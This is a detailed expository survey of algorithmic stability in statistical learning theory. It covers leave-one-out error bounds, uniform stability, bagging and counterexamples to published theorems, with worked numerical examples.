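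Suppose a class contains two classifiers, one that errs on 20% of inputs and one that errs on a separate 21%. When their training errors are nearly equal, deleting one point can make empirical risk minimisation switch between them. The switch changes the loss on 41% of inputs but the risk by only 0.01. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, used an example like this to argue that hypothesis stability is too strong a requirement for many sensible algorithms.

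Error stability alone is not enough, however. The parity rule on coin-flip labels has perfect error stability because its risk is always 1/2, yet its leave-one-out error always differs from it by 1/2. Kearns and Ron found a similar case without random labels. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to N − 1, with N even, and every true label is 0. The algorithm predicts 1 for an input x if t + x modulo N is below N/2, where t is the sum of the training inputs. Its risk is always 1/2. Deleting a point subtracts its input from t and testing on that point adds it back, so all n tests give the same prediction and the leave-one-out error is 0 or 1. The class of predictors has a VC dimension of only 2.

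### A bound on the mean squared gap

Hypothesis stability, by contrast, is enough. For any symmetric classification algorithm, Devroye and Wagner proved that

E(LOO(S) − R(A(S)))² ≤ 1/(2n) + 3β

Here β is the hypothesis stability, which we can replace by the probability that deleting one point changes the prediction at a fresh input.

The proof starts from an identity of Rogers and Wagner. Take four independent points, numbered 0 to 3, and n − 2 common points that belong to every training set. Write e(0|12) for the loss at point 0 after training on the common points plus points 1 and 2, and e(0|1) for the same loss when point 2 is left out of training.

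1. Expand the square. The risk is an average over fresh points, so its square is the average product of the losses at two fresh points. The mean squared gap is therefore (1/n) E[e(1|2)(1 − e(2|1))] + D, where D = E[e(1|2)e(2|1)] − 2E[e(1|2)e(0|12)] + E[e(0|12)e(3|12)].
2. Bound the part before D. The losses e(1|2) and e(2|1) have the same mean p, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the expectation is at most √(p(1 − p)), which is at most 1/2. This gives the term 1/(2n).
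3. Rewrite D. The points are independent and identically distributed, so renumbering them inside an expectation does not change its value. This lets us write D = E[ΔW], with Δ = e(0|12) − e(0|1) and W = e(3|12) + e(3|1) + e(2|01) − e(2|1) − e(1|0) − e(1|02). Multiplying out gives twelve products, eight of which cancel.
4. Bound D. W is three losses minus three losses, so it lies between −3 and 3. D is therefore at most 3E|Δ|, and E|Δ| is the hypothesis stability.

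The same steps work for any loss between 0 and 1. Symmetry matters because the proof treats the training set as an unordered collection.

The bound can be loose, as it is for majority vote on 100 coin flips. If ties go to A, deleting a random point changes the prediction only when the labels are tied and the deleted label is an A, which has probability 0.040. The bound on the mean squared gap is then 0.124, nearly six times the true value of 0.022. The bound and the true value both shrink at the same rate, 1/√n.

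### Nearest neighbours

For the k-nearest-neighbour rule, deleting a training point can change the prediction at a fresh input only if the point is among that input's k nearest neighbours. A randomly chosen point is one of them with probability k/n, so

E(LOO(S) − R(A(S)))² ≤ (6k + 1)/(2n)

With n = 1,000 and k = 5, this bound is 0.0155, so the root-mean-square gap is at most about 0.12. Rogers and Wagner's original bound, (0.25 + 6k)/n + 4k/n², limits the gap to about 0.17. An estimate from a separate test set of 1,000 points would have a root-mean-square error of at most 0.016, which is a much stronger guarantee. But the leave-one-out bound needs no fresh data, and it holds for every distribution and any number of inputs.

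Deleting one of the k neighbours can change the outcome of the vote only when the vote is nearly tied, which happens with probability of order 1/√k. For two classes, Devroye and Wagner used this to reduce the bound on the probability of a changed prediction from k/n to about 1.6√k/n. The bound on the root-mean-square gap then falls from 0.55 to 0.22 with k = 100, but improves only to 0.11 with k = 5.

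A second-moment bound is weak for very small failure probabilities. By Chebyshev's inequality, a gap of more than ε has probability at most (6k + 1)/(2nε²), which falls only in proportion to 1/n. Devroye and Wagner therefore also proved an exponential bound:

P(|LOO(S) − R(A(S))| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/18) + 6 exp(−nε³/(108k(γ + 2)))

The constant γ is the largest number of distinct points that can share the same nearest neighbour. It is 2 on a line, 6 in the plane, and below 3ᵈ in d dimensions. The proof adds a small number of hypothetical points to the sample. These are enough to estimate the risk but too few to change many predictions, because no point can be a near neighbour of very many others.

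At n = 1,000 and k = 5, the bound is vacuous because it exceeds 1, the largest value a probability can take. Even for one-dimensional inputs and ε = 1, the largest possible gap, the second term is 6 exp(−0.46), or about 3.8. The table gives the sample size at which each bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 for k = 5 and one-dimensional inputs.

| Allowed failure probability | Second-moment bound | Exponential bound |
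|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31,000 | 10 million |
| 0.001 | 1.6 million | 19 million |
| 0.000001 | 1.6 billion | 34 million |

The exponential bound is better only when the user needs near certainty and has tens of millions of points.

For rules that take a weighted vote among all the training points, the guarantee is weaker still. When the weights are all 0 or 1 and there are two classes, Devroye and Wagner bound the mean squared gap by 1/(2n) + c/√n, where c is a constant below 24. With c = 24, guaranteeing a root-mean-square gap of at most 0.1 takes nearly six million points. Their theorem does not cover smooth weights such as the Gaussian kernel, because it requires the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero weight to be finite.

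### Sanity-check bounds

For an empirical risk minimiser over a class of VC dimension d, the training error already has an error bound of order √(d/n), up to logarithms, as an estimate of the risk. Kearns and Ron aimed only to show that the leave-one-out error is not much worse, and called such results "sanity-check bounds".

In the realisable case, where some predictor in the class has zero risk, hypothesis stability is enough to guarantee that the leave-one-out error is close to the risk. Any predictor with zero training error must be close to the zero-risk predictor once n is large, so the predictors trained with and without one point are close to each other. Sean Holden proved this kind of bound for two algorithms, and Kearns and Ron extended it to every symmetric algorithm that always achieves zero training error.

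When no predictor in the class is perfect, two good ones can be far apart, as in the example with risks of 20% and 21%. Kearns and Ron therefore turned to error stability. For any empirical risk minimiser under 0-1 loss, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

|LOO(S) − R(A(S))| ≤ (8/δ) √((d + 1)(ln(9n/d) + 2)/n)

The argument has three parts.

1. Leave-one-out cannot be much too low. If the full predictor errs on a training point, the predictor trained without that point must err on it too. Otherwise the second predictor would make fewer errors on the whole sample than the full one, which is impossible because the full one minimises the training error. So the leave-one-out error is never below the training error, and the training error is rarely far below the risk.
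2. Leave-one-out is about right on average. Its expectation is the expected risk at size n − 1. With and without the deleted point, the chosen predictor's risk is close to the lowest in the class, so empirical risk minimisers over such classes are automatically error-stable.
3. A quantity that is almost never far below zero, and has an average near zero, cannot often be far above zero. Applying this to the gap between the leave-one-out error and the risk gives the bound, and also the factor 1/δ.

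The same argument covers some other algorithms, with a bound that depends on their error stability. Kearns and Ron applied it to randomised algorithms that choose each predictor with a probability that falls exponentially with its number of training errors. They could not prove that the leave-one-out error stays above the training error for methods such as decision trees and neural networks, though they expected this to hold in practice.

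The factor 1/δ makes the leave-one-out bound much looser. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 points, the bound is about 50, while the corresponding guarantee for the training error is 0.52. Reducing the guarantee to 0.1 takes about 42,000 points for the training error and over 600 million for leave-one-out.

A better proof could improve the constant 8 but not the dependence on δ. With majority vote on coin flips, a tie has probability of order 1/√n, and the estimate is then off by 1/2. A bound that depended on δ only through log(1/δ), like the one for the training error, would imply that such a large gap is exponentially rare.

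Ties also show how weak a guarantee of "not much worse" can be. On 100 coin flips, the training error of majority vote has a root-mean-square error of 0.05, compared with 0.15 for leave-one-out. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* points out that the ratio of the two mean squared errors grows like √n, even though the sanity-check bound still holds.

### A theorem that fails as stated

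Kearns and Ron also claimed that error stability is necessary. According to their Theorem 5.3, if deleting a point changes the risk by at least β₂ with probability more than β₁, then for every τ ≥ 0

P(|LOO(S) − R(A(S))| ≥ τ) ≥ β₁β₂/2 − τ

Ido Nachum, Rüdiger Urbanke and Thomas Weinberger give a counterexample to this claim in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*. The claim seems plausible because leave-one-out tests predictors trained on n − 1 points, so the estimate ought to be wrong if their risk differs from that of the full predictor.

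Inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 above 1/2 and 0 below. The sample has two points. When trained on one point, the algorithm always predicts 0, so its risk is 1/2. When trained on both, it predicts 1 between 1/2 − p/2 and 1 − p/2 and 0 elsewhere, where p is the share of the two points labelled 1. It is then wrong on two intervals of length p/2, so its risk is p.

| Labels in the sample | Probability | Leave-one-out error | Risk of the full predictor | Risk after a deletion |
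|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The leave-one-out error equals the risk on every sample, yet deleting a point changes the risk by 1/2 on half of all samples. With β₂ = 1/2 and β₁ = 0.49, the theorem would imply that the leave-one-out error and the risk differ by at least 0.1 on more than 2% of samples.

Kearns and Ron correctly note that the expected gap between the leave-one-out error and the risk equals the expected change in risk when a point is deleted. They then observe that this change is at least β₂ in one direction with probability at least β₁/2, and conclude that its expectation is at least β₁β₂/2. That does not follow, because changes in the opposite direction can cancel these. In the table, the deletion raises the risk by 1/2 in the first row and lowers it by 1/2 in the last, so the expected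 change is zero.

The upper bounds do not depend on this theorem. The step is also valid if deleting a point never lowers the risk, because there is then nothing to cancel. The counterexample is artificial, since few people would use an algorithm that ignores a single training point but reacts strongly to two. Still, Nachum and his co-authors say it remains unclear in general when an accurate estimate requires error stability.

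### Sharper bounds on the variance

Under a smooth loss, deleting one point usually changes every prediction slightly, and the square of a small change is much smaller than the change itself. In 2011, Satyen Kale, Ravi Kumar and Sergei Vassilvitskii tried to exploit this by bounding the variance of k-fold cross-validation using the average squared change in the loss at a fresh point when one training point is replaced.

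*Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* identifies an error in the proof of their main theorem. The proof considers the gap between the average loss on one fold and the risk of the predictor tested there. It assumes that, with this test fold held fixed, the gap averages to zero over another fold used for training. This can fail because the fixed test fold may be unusually hard. For example, if the algorithm always returns the same classifier, with a risk of 0.2, and that classifier has an error rate of 0.4 on the test fold, the gap is 0.2 whatever the training data. The published bound therefore does not follow from the proof.

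Kumar, Lokshtanov and colleagues (2013), in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Cross-Validation via Loss Stability*, avoid this step and get a stronger result. They subtract the predictor's risk from each loss, and let γ be the average squared change in this centred loss when one training point is replaced. They call γ "loss stability", a name that other papers use for error stability. For leave-one-out, their theorem becomes

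E(LOO(S) − R̄)² ≤ v/n + (1 − 1/n)γ

where R̄ is the average risk of the n predictors that leave-one-out tests, and v is the average variance of the loss at a fresh point. With independent tests, only the term v/n would remain.

The second term bounds the covariance between the tests at any two points, say 1 and 2. Kumar and colleagues show that this covariance is the average product of two effects: how much replacing point 1 in training changes the test at point 2, and how much replacing point 2 changes the test at point 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most γ.

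The bound can be close to the true value, as it is for the sample mean under squared loss. For 100 normal observations with variance σ², γ is 8σ⁴/99², and the bound on the root-mean-square gap is 0.146σ², compared with a true value of 0.144σ². Under 0-1 loss, squaring the change in loss helps little, because a change of 0 or 1 does not shrink when squared. For majority vote, γ is of order 1/√n, so the bound is again no better than order 1/√n.

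Stability bounds can also be a poor guide to choosing the number of folds. Removing a whole fold disturbs the predictor more than removing one point, so the usual bounds get worse as the folds get larger. But two folds are best for majority vote on coin flips, and there the bound of Kumar and colleagues is too large by a factor of order √n.

### Thinner tails

To replace the factor 1/δ with a logarithm, we have to limit large changes in the loss as well as average ones. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2017), in *An a Priori Exponential Tail Bound for k-Folds Cross-Validation*, do this with a whole family of measures. For q ≥ 1, the leave-one-out version is

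β_q = (E|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)|^q)^(1/q)

With q = 1, this condition is hypothesis stability, and larger values of q give more weight to rare large changes. The condition depends on the distribution of the data, unlike uniform stability, which no non-trivial classifier satisfies under 0-1 loss with β below 1.

The proof splits the gap between the leave-one-out error and the risk into the deviation of the estimate from its mean, the deviation of the risk from its mean, and the difference between the two means. It bounds the two deviations with a stronger form of the Efron–Stein inequality. The original inequality bounds the variance of a function of independent variables by the expected sum of squared changes from leaving out each variable in turn. In the stronger form, the function has thin tails if that sum rarely takes large values. The leave-one-out error converges to the risk if β_q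 shrinks faster than 1/√n for the relevant values of q. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty and bounded inputs satisfies this condition because its β_q is of order 1/n. The resulting bound on the gap is of order 1/√n, and in *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules* (2019), a later version of the work, it depends on δ only through log(2/δ) and its square root.

These results do not help much with nearest neighbours under 0-1 loss. If deleting a point changes the loss with probability P, then β_q is P^(1/q). With noisy labels, P is of order 1/n, so β₄ is of order n^(−1/4), which is too large for the condition. Devroye and Wagner's exponential bound avoids this problem by using the geometry of neighbours.

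Avelin and Viitasaari (2022), in *Concentration inequalities for leave-one-out cross-validation*, drop the assumption that losses are bounded. They instead require that the data's distribution have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's (more precisely, that it satisfy a logarithmic Sobolev inequality) and that small shifts in the data change the fitted loss only slightly. AI agents supervised by Avelin and Viitasaari have since written computer-checked proofs of the main theorems.

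For the sample mean of 1,000 standard normal observations, judged by absolute error, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the risk exceeds the leave-one-out error by at most about 0.23. The actual 95% limit is about 0.03, so the bound is valid and usable but roughly seven times too large. The theorem also applies to squared error, but its bound on the probability of a large gap then falls more slowly as the gap grows.

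Ordinary linear regression is harder, because the fitted slope becomes extremely sensitive when the inputs happen to lie close together. Avelin and Viitasaari show that such samples are exponentially rare and prove their bound on the rest. The probability that the leave-one-out error and the risk differ by more than a fixed amount then shrinks exponentially with n. But the proof uses a constant of about 90,000, and even if all the other constants were 1, guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 with 95% probability would take more than 50 million points.

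### Making an algorithm stable

All these guarantees require the user to know that the algorithm is stable. Mathematicians have proved stability for nearest neighbours and ridge regression, but many modern algorithms are too complicated to analyse. One solution is to change the algorithm.

Bagging trains an algorithm on many random subsets of the data, called bags, and averages the predictions. Leo Breiman proposed it in 1996 to stabilise unstable methods. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved that it does so for any algorithm whose predictions lie in a bounded range. Let f(x) be the bagged prediction at x, and f∖i(x) the prediction after deleting point i. If each bag contains a share p of the data, drawn without replacement, and there are enough bags, then the fraction of points whose deletion changes the prediction by more than ε is at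 most of order

p/((1 − p)nε²)

This holds for every data set and every x, so it does not even require independent data.

We can see why by looking at how one point influences the average. The prediction without point i is the average over the bags that omit it. The change caused by deleting i therefore depends on the covariance between a bag's prediction and the presence of i in the bag. Different points enter a bag almost independently of each other, so the prediction cannot be strongly correlated with many of them at once. For predictions between 0 and 1, this gives

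(1/n) Σᵢ (f(x) − f∖i(x))² ≤ p/(4(n − 1)(1 − p))

With 1,000 points and bags of 500, the root-mean-square change in the prediction from deleting one point is at most 0.016, and at most 10% of deletions can change the prediction by more than 0.05.

Together with the bound of Kumar and colleagues, this gives a guarantee that requires no knowledge of the original algorithm. Suppose the labels also lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is the absolute error. With 1,000 independent points, the leave-one-out error of the bagged predictor has a root-mean-square distance of at most 0.027 from the average risk of the leave-one-out predictors. That average is within 0.016 of the risk of the full bagged predictor, so the leave-one-out error has a root-mean-square distance of at most 0.043 from that risk. This bound is much smaller than the 0.12 for five nearest neighbours under 0-1 loss.

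The guarantee applies to the averaged prediction, not to a yes-or-no decision based on it. If a classifier predicts A whenever the average exceeds 1/2, a tiny change in the average can still reverse the decision. Bagging also produces a different predictor, which may be less accurate than the original.

Bagging does not make the training error reliable either. Suppose we bag the one-nearest-neighbour rule with p = 1/2. Each training point appears in half the bags, where the rule predicts its label correctly, so deleting the point can change the prediction at its own input by 1/2. The theorem allows this because few other points have much influence there. This influence does not affect the leave-one-out error, which never tests a point on a predictor trained on it.

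*Stabilizing black-box algorithms through task-oriented randomization* (2026) generates several noisy versions of the data set instead of drawing bags. It proves a stability guarantee that improves with the number of noisy versions, and examines how much the new predictions differ from the original algorithm's.

### Testing for stability

A user who wants to keep the original algorithm could try to test its stability by running it on various data sets and observing how much the predictions change when a point is removed. Kim and Barber formalised this in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021). A black-box test can train the algorithm any number of times, on real or simulated data, and each run can depend on the results of earlier ones. The test must work without access to the algorithm's inner workings and be valid for every algorithm and every distribution. Kim and Barber proved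 that such tests have limited power when data are scarce.

Instability is hard to detect when an algorithm is stable on almost every sample. Suppose it is unstable on 5% of samples of size n. A tester with ten separate samples would see no instability 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unstable sample, the tester would need 59 samples, or 59 times as much data as the algorithm uses for training. Simulated data cannot replace these samples without further assumptions, because the algorithm might be unstable only on patterns that the simulation does not reproduce.

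*Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) adds a limit on how much training a tester can do. Testing stability remains hard even if the tester can read the exact formula of every fitted model, not just its predictions at chosen points.

The n refits that leave-one-out already requires show how stable the algorithm is on the given sample, but this can be misleading. If majority vote receives 52 As and 48 Bs, no single deletion changes its prediction, so it looks perfectly stable. Another sample from the same distribution might be tied, in which case a single deletion can change the prediction.

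## How did stability under deletion become a theory of generalisation?

Rogers, Wagner and Devroye used stability to show that the leave-one-out error is close to the risk. In 2002, Bousquet and Elisseeff showed that a stronger form of stability also keeps the training error close to the risk. Stability thus became a way to prove generalisation bounds without computing the leave-one-out error or measuring the richness of the class of predictors.

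Bounds based on the VC dimension cover every predictor in the class at once, including those that the algorithm would never choose. They are no use for nearest neighbours, which can label any number of points in every possible way. Stability depends only on how the algorithm's output responds to its data. As *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out, nothing in the definition of stability favours any particular form of predictor. Stability means that a low training error can be trusted, but it does not by itself make the risk low, since an algorithm that always returns the same bad predictor is perfectly stable.

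### Uniform stability

An algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every sample S of size n, every i and every point z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

Hypothesis stability is an average over samples, whereas uniform stability must hold even for the worst sample and test point. Setting the test point z to the deleted point zᵢ and averaging over i shows that the training error and the leave-one-out error differ by at most β on every sample. One-nearest-neighbour therefore cannot be uniformly stable with a small β, because its training error is zero and its leave-one-out error usually is not.

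The expected leave-one-out error is Rₙ₋₁, and deleting a point changes the risk by at most β. The expected training error is therefore within 2β of the expected risk at size n. To turn this into a high-probability bound, Bousquet and Elisseeff used an inequality that Colin McDiarmid had published in 1989. It applies to any function F of n independent data points. If replacing any one point changes F by at most c, then

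P(F − E[F] ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²/(nc²))

For example, changing one of 1,000 fair coin flips changes the share of heads by at most 0.001. With c = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, the probability of at least 55% heads is at most exp(−5), or about 0.007.

Bousquet and Elisseeff applied the inequality to the gap between risk and training error, F = R(A(S)) − TR(S), for losses between 0 and M.

1. Replacing a training point means deleting one and adding another, so it changes the loss at any fixed point by at most 2β. The risk therefore changes by at most 2β.
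2. The training error changes by at most 2β + M/n, where M/n allows for the different loss on the replaced point itself.
3. So c = 4β + M/n, and E[F] is at most 2β.

Setting McDiarmid's probability equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(A(S)) ≤ TR(S) + 2β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The same argument for the leave-one-out error gives

R(A(S)) ≤ LOO(S) + β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

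(Strictly, the second bound also involves the stability at size n − 1, which Bousquet and Elisseeff replace by β. When β is of order 1/n, this makes almost no difference.)

### How stable is kernel regression?

Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values k(x, xⱼ), which measure how similar an input x is to each training input. With absolute error as the loss, the algorithm chooses the function f that minimises

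(1/n) Σⱼ |f(xⱼ) − yⱼ| + λ‖f‖²

The norm ‖f‖ is large for functions that vary sharply, so a larger λ gives smoother predictions. If k(x, x) is at most 1, as it is for the Gaussian kernel, then |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ at every x.

Let f′ be the minimiser after we drop the i-th loss from this formula, and let D = ‖f − f′‖.

1. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards, so moving a distance D from its minimum raises it by at least λD². This applies to f′ in the full objective and to f in the reduced one.
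2. Adding the two inequalities cancels everything except the i-th loss: 2λD² ≤ (|f′(xᵢ) − yᵢ| − |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ|)/n.
3. The right side is at most |f′(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|/n, which is at most D/n. Hence D ≤ 1/(2λn).
4. The loss at any point changes by at most D, so β ≤ 1/(2λn).

For other convex losses, Bousquet and Elisseeff give β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn), where σ bounds how fast the loss changes with the prediction and κ² is the largest value of k(x, x).

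With λ = 0.1 and 1,000 points, β is at most 0.005. Suppose the labels lie between 0 and 1 and we clip the predictions to the same range, so that M = 1. The table gives the resulting limit on how far the risk can exceed the training error, with 95% probability.

| λ | 1,000 points | 10,000 points | 100,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.081 |
| 0.01 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 0.78 |
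| 1/√n | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.45 |

Any value above 1 is uninformative, because the loss cannot exceed 1. The first row has a good value, but its penalty, λ = 1, is so heavy that no prediction can exceed 1/2.

In the last row, more data hardly helps. The largest term in the bound is β√(8n ln(1/δ)), which shrinks only if β shrinks faster than 1/√n. For kernel regression, this means that λ must shrink more slowly than 1/√n. Yet *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) points out that, for convex problems in general, a λ of about 1/√n gives the best guarantee on the expected risk. With that λ, the bound does not approach zero as n grows.

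### Removing the factor √n

The problem is that the proof does not use the fact that, under uniform stability, the errors at different training points are nearly uncorrelated. It would give the same bound if the errors at all n points always moved together.

Feldman and Vondrák showed this with a version of leave-one-out that replaces the deleted point with a fresh one. Stability keeps this estimate close to the training error. As in the bound of Kumar and colleagues, the covariance between two tests is an average product of two effects. Each effect is of order β here, so the covariance is of order β². If β now bounds the effect of replacing a point and losses lie between 0 and 1, the mean squared gap between risk and training error is at most 16β² + 2/n. A typical gap is therefore of order β + 1/√n, rather than β√n.

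An equally good high-probability bound took eight more years to prove. Feldman and Vondrák first reduced the stability term from β√n to √β. A simple argument fixes all but m of the training points and applies the 2002 bound to those m. This gives a gap of order β√m + 1/√m, which is smallest at m = 1/β, where it equals 2√β. This is the improvement Bousquet and Elisseeff had hoped for, because when β is of order 1/(λn), the gap is of order 1/√(λn).

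In *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, Feldman and Vondrák (2019) then made the stability term proportional to β, up to logarithmic factors. In *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) removed one of the logarithms with a much shorter proof. They grouped the points into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to n, and the remaining log n came from summing over about log₂ n block sizes. In *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (August 2026) avoided the blocks and removed the last logarithm.

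The table compares the bounds for a fixed δ and losses between 0 and 1, ignoring constants.

| Bound | Gap between risk and training error | With β = 1/√n | With β = 1/√n and a million points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | β√n + 1/√n | does not shrink | 1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √β + 1/√n | n^(−1/4) | 0.03 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | β(log n)² + 1/√n | (log n)²/√n | 0.19 |
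| Bousquet and colleagues | β log n + 1/√n | (log n)/√n | 0.014 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | β + 1/√n | 1/√n | 0.001 |

If we ignore constants, Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 bound is tighter than their 2018 bound only beyond about 200 billion points. The constants also affect how many points a guarantee requires. If replacing one of n points changes the loss by at most 1/√n, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% probability requires about 4 billion points under the 2018 bound and 7.6 million under Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's bound.

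The new rate cannot be improved without further assumptions. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) had already constructed stable algorithms whose gap reaches order β + 1/√n with constant probability. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, extended this to very small δ, using a single learning problem where the gap reaches order β log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n). The problem is ordinary regression with absolute error and labels that are all zero, but it needs exponentially many input features. A proof that uses more than an algorithm's stability may still give a better bound for that algorithm. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, do this for losses that curve upwards at a rate of at least λ, showing that the risk of an empirical risk minimiser exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most order log(1/δ)/(λn).

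### Deleting a point or replacing it

All the bounds since 2018 assume that replacing a training point has little effect. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) distinguishes this assumption from leave-one-out stability, which compares samples of different sizes. If deleting a point changes the loss by at most β, replacing one changes it by at most 2β, so the newer bounds apply. They also apply to the leave-one-out error, with an extra β.

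The converse fails for Lei's artificial rule, which adds 1 to the sample mean when n is odd. With bounded labels, replacing one of many points barely changes the rule's output, so its training error is close to its risk. However, its leave-one-out error is wrong by about 1. A proof of stability under replacement is therefore enough to trust the training error, but not the leave-one-out error.

The term "leave-one-out" does not always mean that a point is deleted. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) uses an average form of "leave-one-out" stability to bound the risk of sharpness-aware gradient descent, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low under small perturbations. Its leave-one-out samples replace one point with another.

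### What uniform stability excludes

The main objection to uniform stability is that very few classifiers have it. Under 0-1 loss with two labels, changing a prediction changes the loss by 1, so if β is below 1, deleting a point can never change a prediction. Since we can turn any sample into any other by exchanging one point at a time, a deterministic algorithm must return the same classifier for all of them. Kutin and Niyogi (2013), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, which dates back to 2002, add that empirical risk minimisation over a finite class has a similar problem under other losses. However large n is, there are two samples that differ in one point but lead to different predictors, and the loss jumps between them.

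Bousquet and Elisseeff responded by measuring the error of a classifier's score instead of its decision. The labels are −1 and 1, and the classifier predicts the sign of f(x). Their margin loss is 1 when yf(x) is zero or negative, and falls linearly to 0 as yf(x) rises to a chosen width w. If deletion changes the score by at most β, it changes this loss by at most β/w. The margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so a bound on its average also bounds the probability of a mistake. However, correctly classified points with yf(x) below w count as partial errors. For a support vector machine without an intercept, with w = 1 and k(x, x) at most 1, the limits in the kernel regression table hold unchanged.

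Another approach is to randomise the prediction. If the probability of predicting each label changes smoothly with the data, so does the expected 0-1 loss. Feldman and Vondrák applied this to differentially private prediction, which protects privacy by limiting how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. With privacy level ε, replacing one training point changes the expected loss by at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.01 when ε = 0.01. The resulting guarantee is for the loss averaged over the algorithm's random choices.

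Uniform stability also applies to methods other than kernel regression. Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms*, studied which penalties guarantee it. In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer proved uniform stability for gradient descent on smooth convex losses, where β grows with the sum of the step sizes.

None of this helps with interpolating algorithms, whose training error is zero whatever their risk. Bousquet and colleagues suggest using the leave-one-out error instead, with a definition of stability that ignores test points already in the training set. Their proof would carry over, but they note that it is still hard to show that realistic interpolating algorithms are stable in this sense.

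### Stability on most samples

Kutin and Niyogi allowed stability to fail on rare samples. They found two conditions that together keep the training error close to the risk, each of which may fail with a small probability δ:

- Cross-validation stability: putting a fresh point u into the sample in place of another point changes the loss at u by at most β.
- Overlap stability: replacing one training point changes the average loss on the other n − 1 by at most β.

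Cross-validation stability rules out memorising. Suppose a rule returns the stored label within a tiny distance of each training point and predicts 1 everywhere else. Its training error is zero even if half of all labels are −1, and replacing a training point barely changes the rule's risk. But the rule is not cross-validation stable, because adding a point labelled −1 to the sample corrects the prediction at that point.

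If β is at most c/n, δ is exponentially small and losses lie between 0 and M, then for large n and a suitable range of τ

P(|R(A(S)) − TR(S)| > τ) ≤ 4 exp(−τ²n/(1440(c + M)²))

Even with c = 0 and M = 1, it takes about 630,000 points to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% probability.

In the realisable case, empirical risk minimisation under 0-1 loss has zero loss at every sample point. Adding a point u to the sample therefore changes the loss at u only if the original predictor was wrong there, which happens with probability Rₙ, the expected risk. Kutin and Niyogi conclude that a class has finite VC dimension exactly when the cross-validation stability parameter δ is exponentially small for every distribution.

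This cannot be right as stated. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the label changes at 1/2, and the algorithm puts its threshold midway between the nearest points of opposite labels. The VC dimension is 1, but the expected risk is about 1/(2n), not exponentially small. The equivalence does hold if δ only has to tend to zero at a rate that is the same for every distribution, but then the exponential bound above no longer applies.

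Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical Learning*, a memo that became a journal article in 2006, found a leave-one-out condition that is both necessary and sufficient for empirical risk minimisation to be consistent. Consistency means that, for every distribution, the risk approaches the lowest in the class as n grows. The condition is that the difference

ℓ(A(S∖i), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)

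tends to zero in probability. In other words, a point's own presence in the training data must eventually stop mattering to the loss on that point.

For an empirical risk minimiser the difference is never negative, because removing a point from training cannot improve the fit to that point. Its average over i is LOO(S) − TR(S). We also know that the expected training error is at most R(h*), the lowest risk in the class, so

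0 ≤ Rₙ₋₁ − R(h*) ≤ Rₙ₋₁ − E[TR(S)] = E[LOO(S) − TR(S)]

With bounded losses, the condition makes the right side tend to zero, so the expected risk approaches the lowest risk in the class. Conversely, if the risk and the training error both approach R(h*), the right side tends to zero. The individual differences are all nonnegative, so they tend to zero too.

For symmetric algorithms that do not minimise the training error, Mukherjee and colleagues also require that deleting a point has little effect on the risk and the training error. Together, the three conditions ensure that the training error approaches the risk.

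### Learning without uniform convergence

The converse requires the training error to approach R(h*), which usually follows from uniform convergence, meaning that the largest gap between training error and risk, over all predictors in the class, tends to zero at a rate that does not depend on the distribution. In classification and regression, a problem is learnable if and only if uniform convergence holds. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, therefore objected that Mukherjee and colleagues had shown stability to be necessary only in settings where uniform convergence already determined whether a problem was learnable.

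They found problems that can be learned although uniform convergence fails, in a more general setting that includes clustering and convex optimisation. In a simple version of one of their examples, each data point is a random pattern that switches each of d coordinates on or off with equal probability. The algorithm must choose a vector w of length at most 1, and the loss is the length of w after we set its switched-off coordinates to zero. The zero vector has zero risk.

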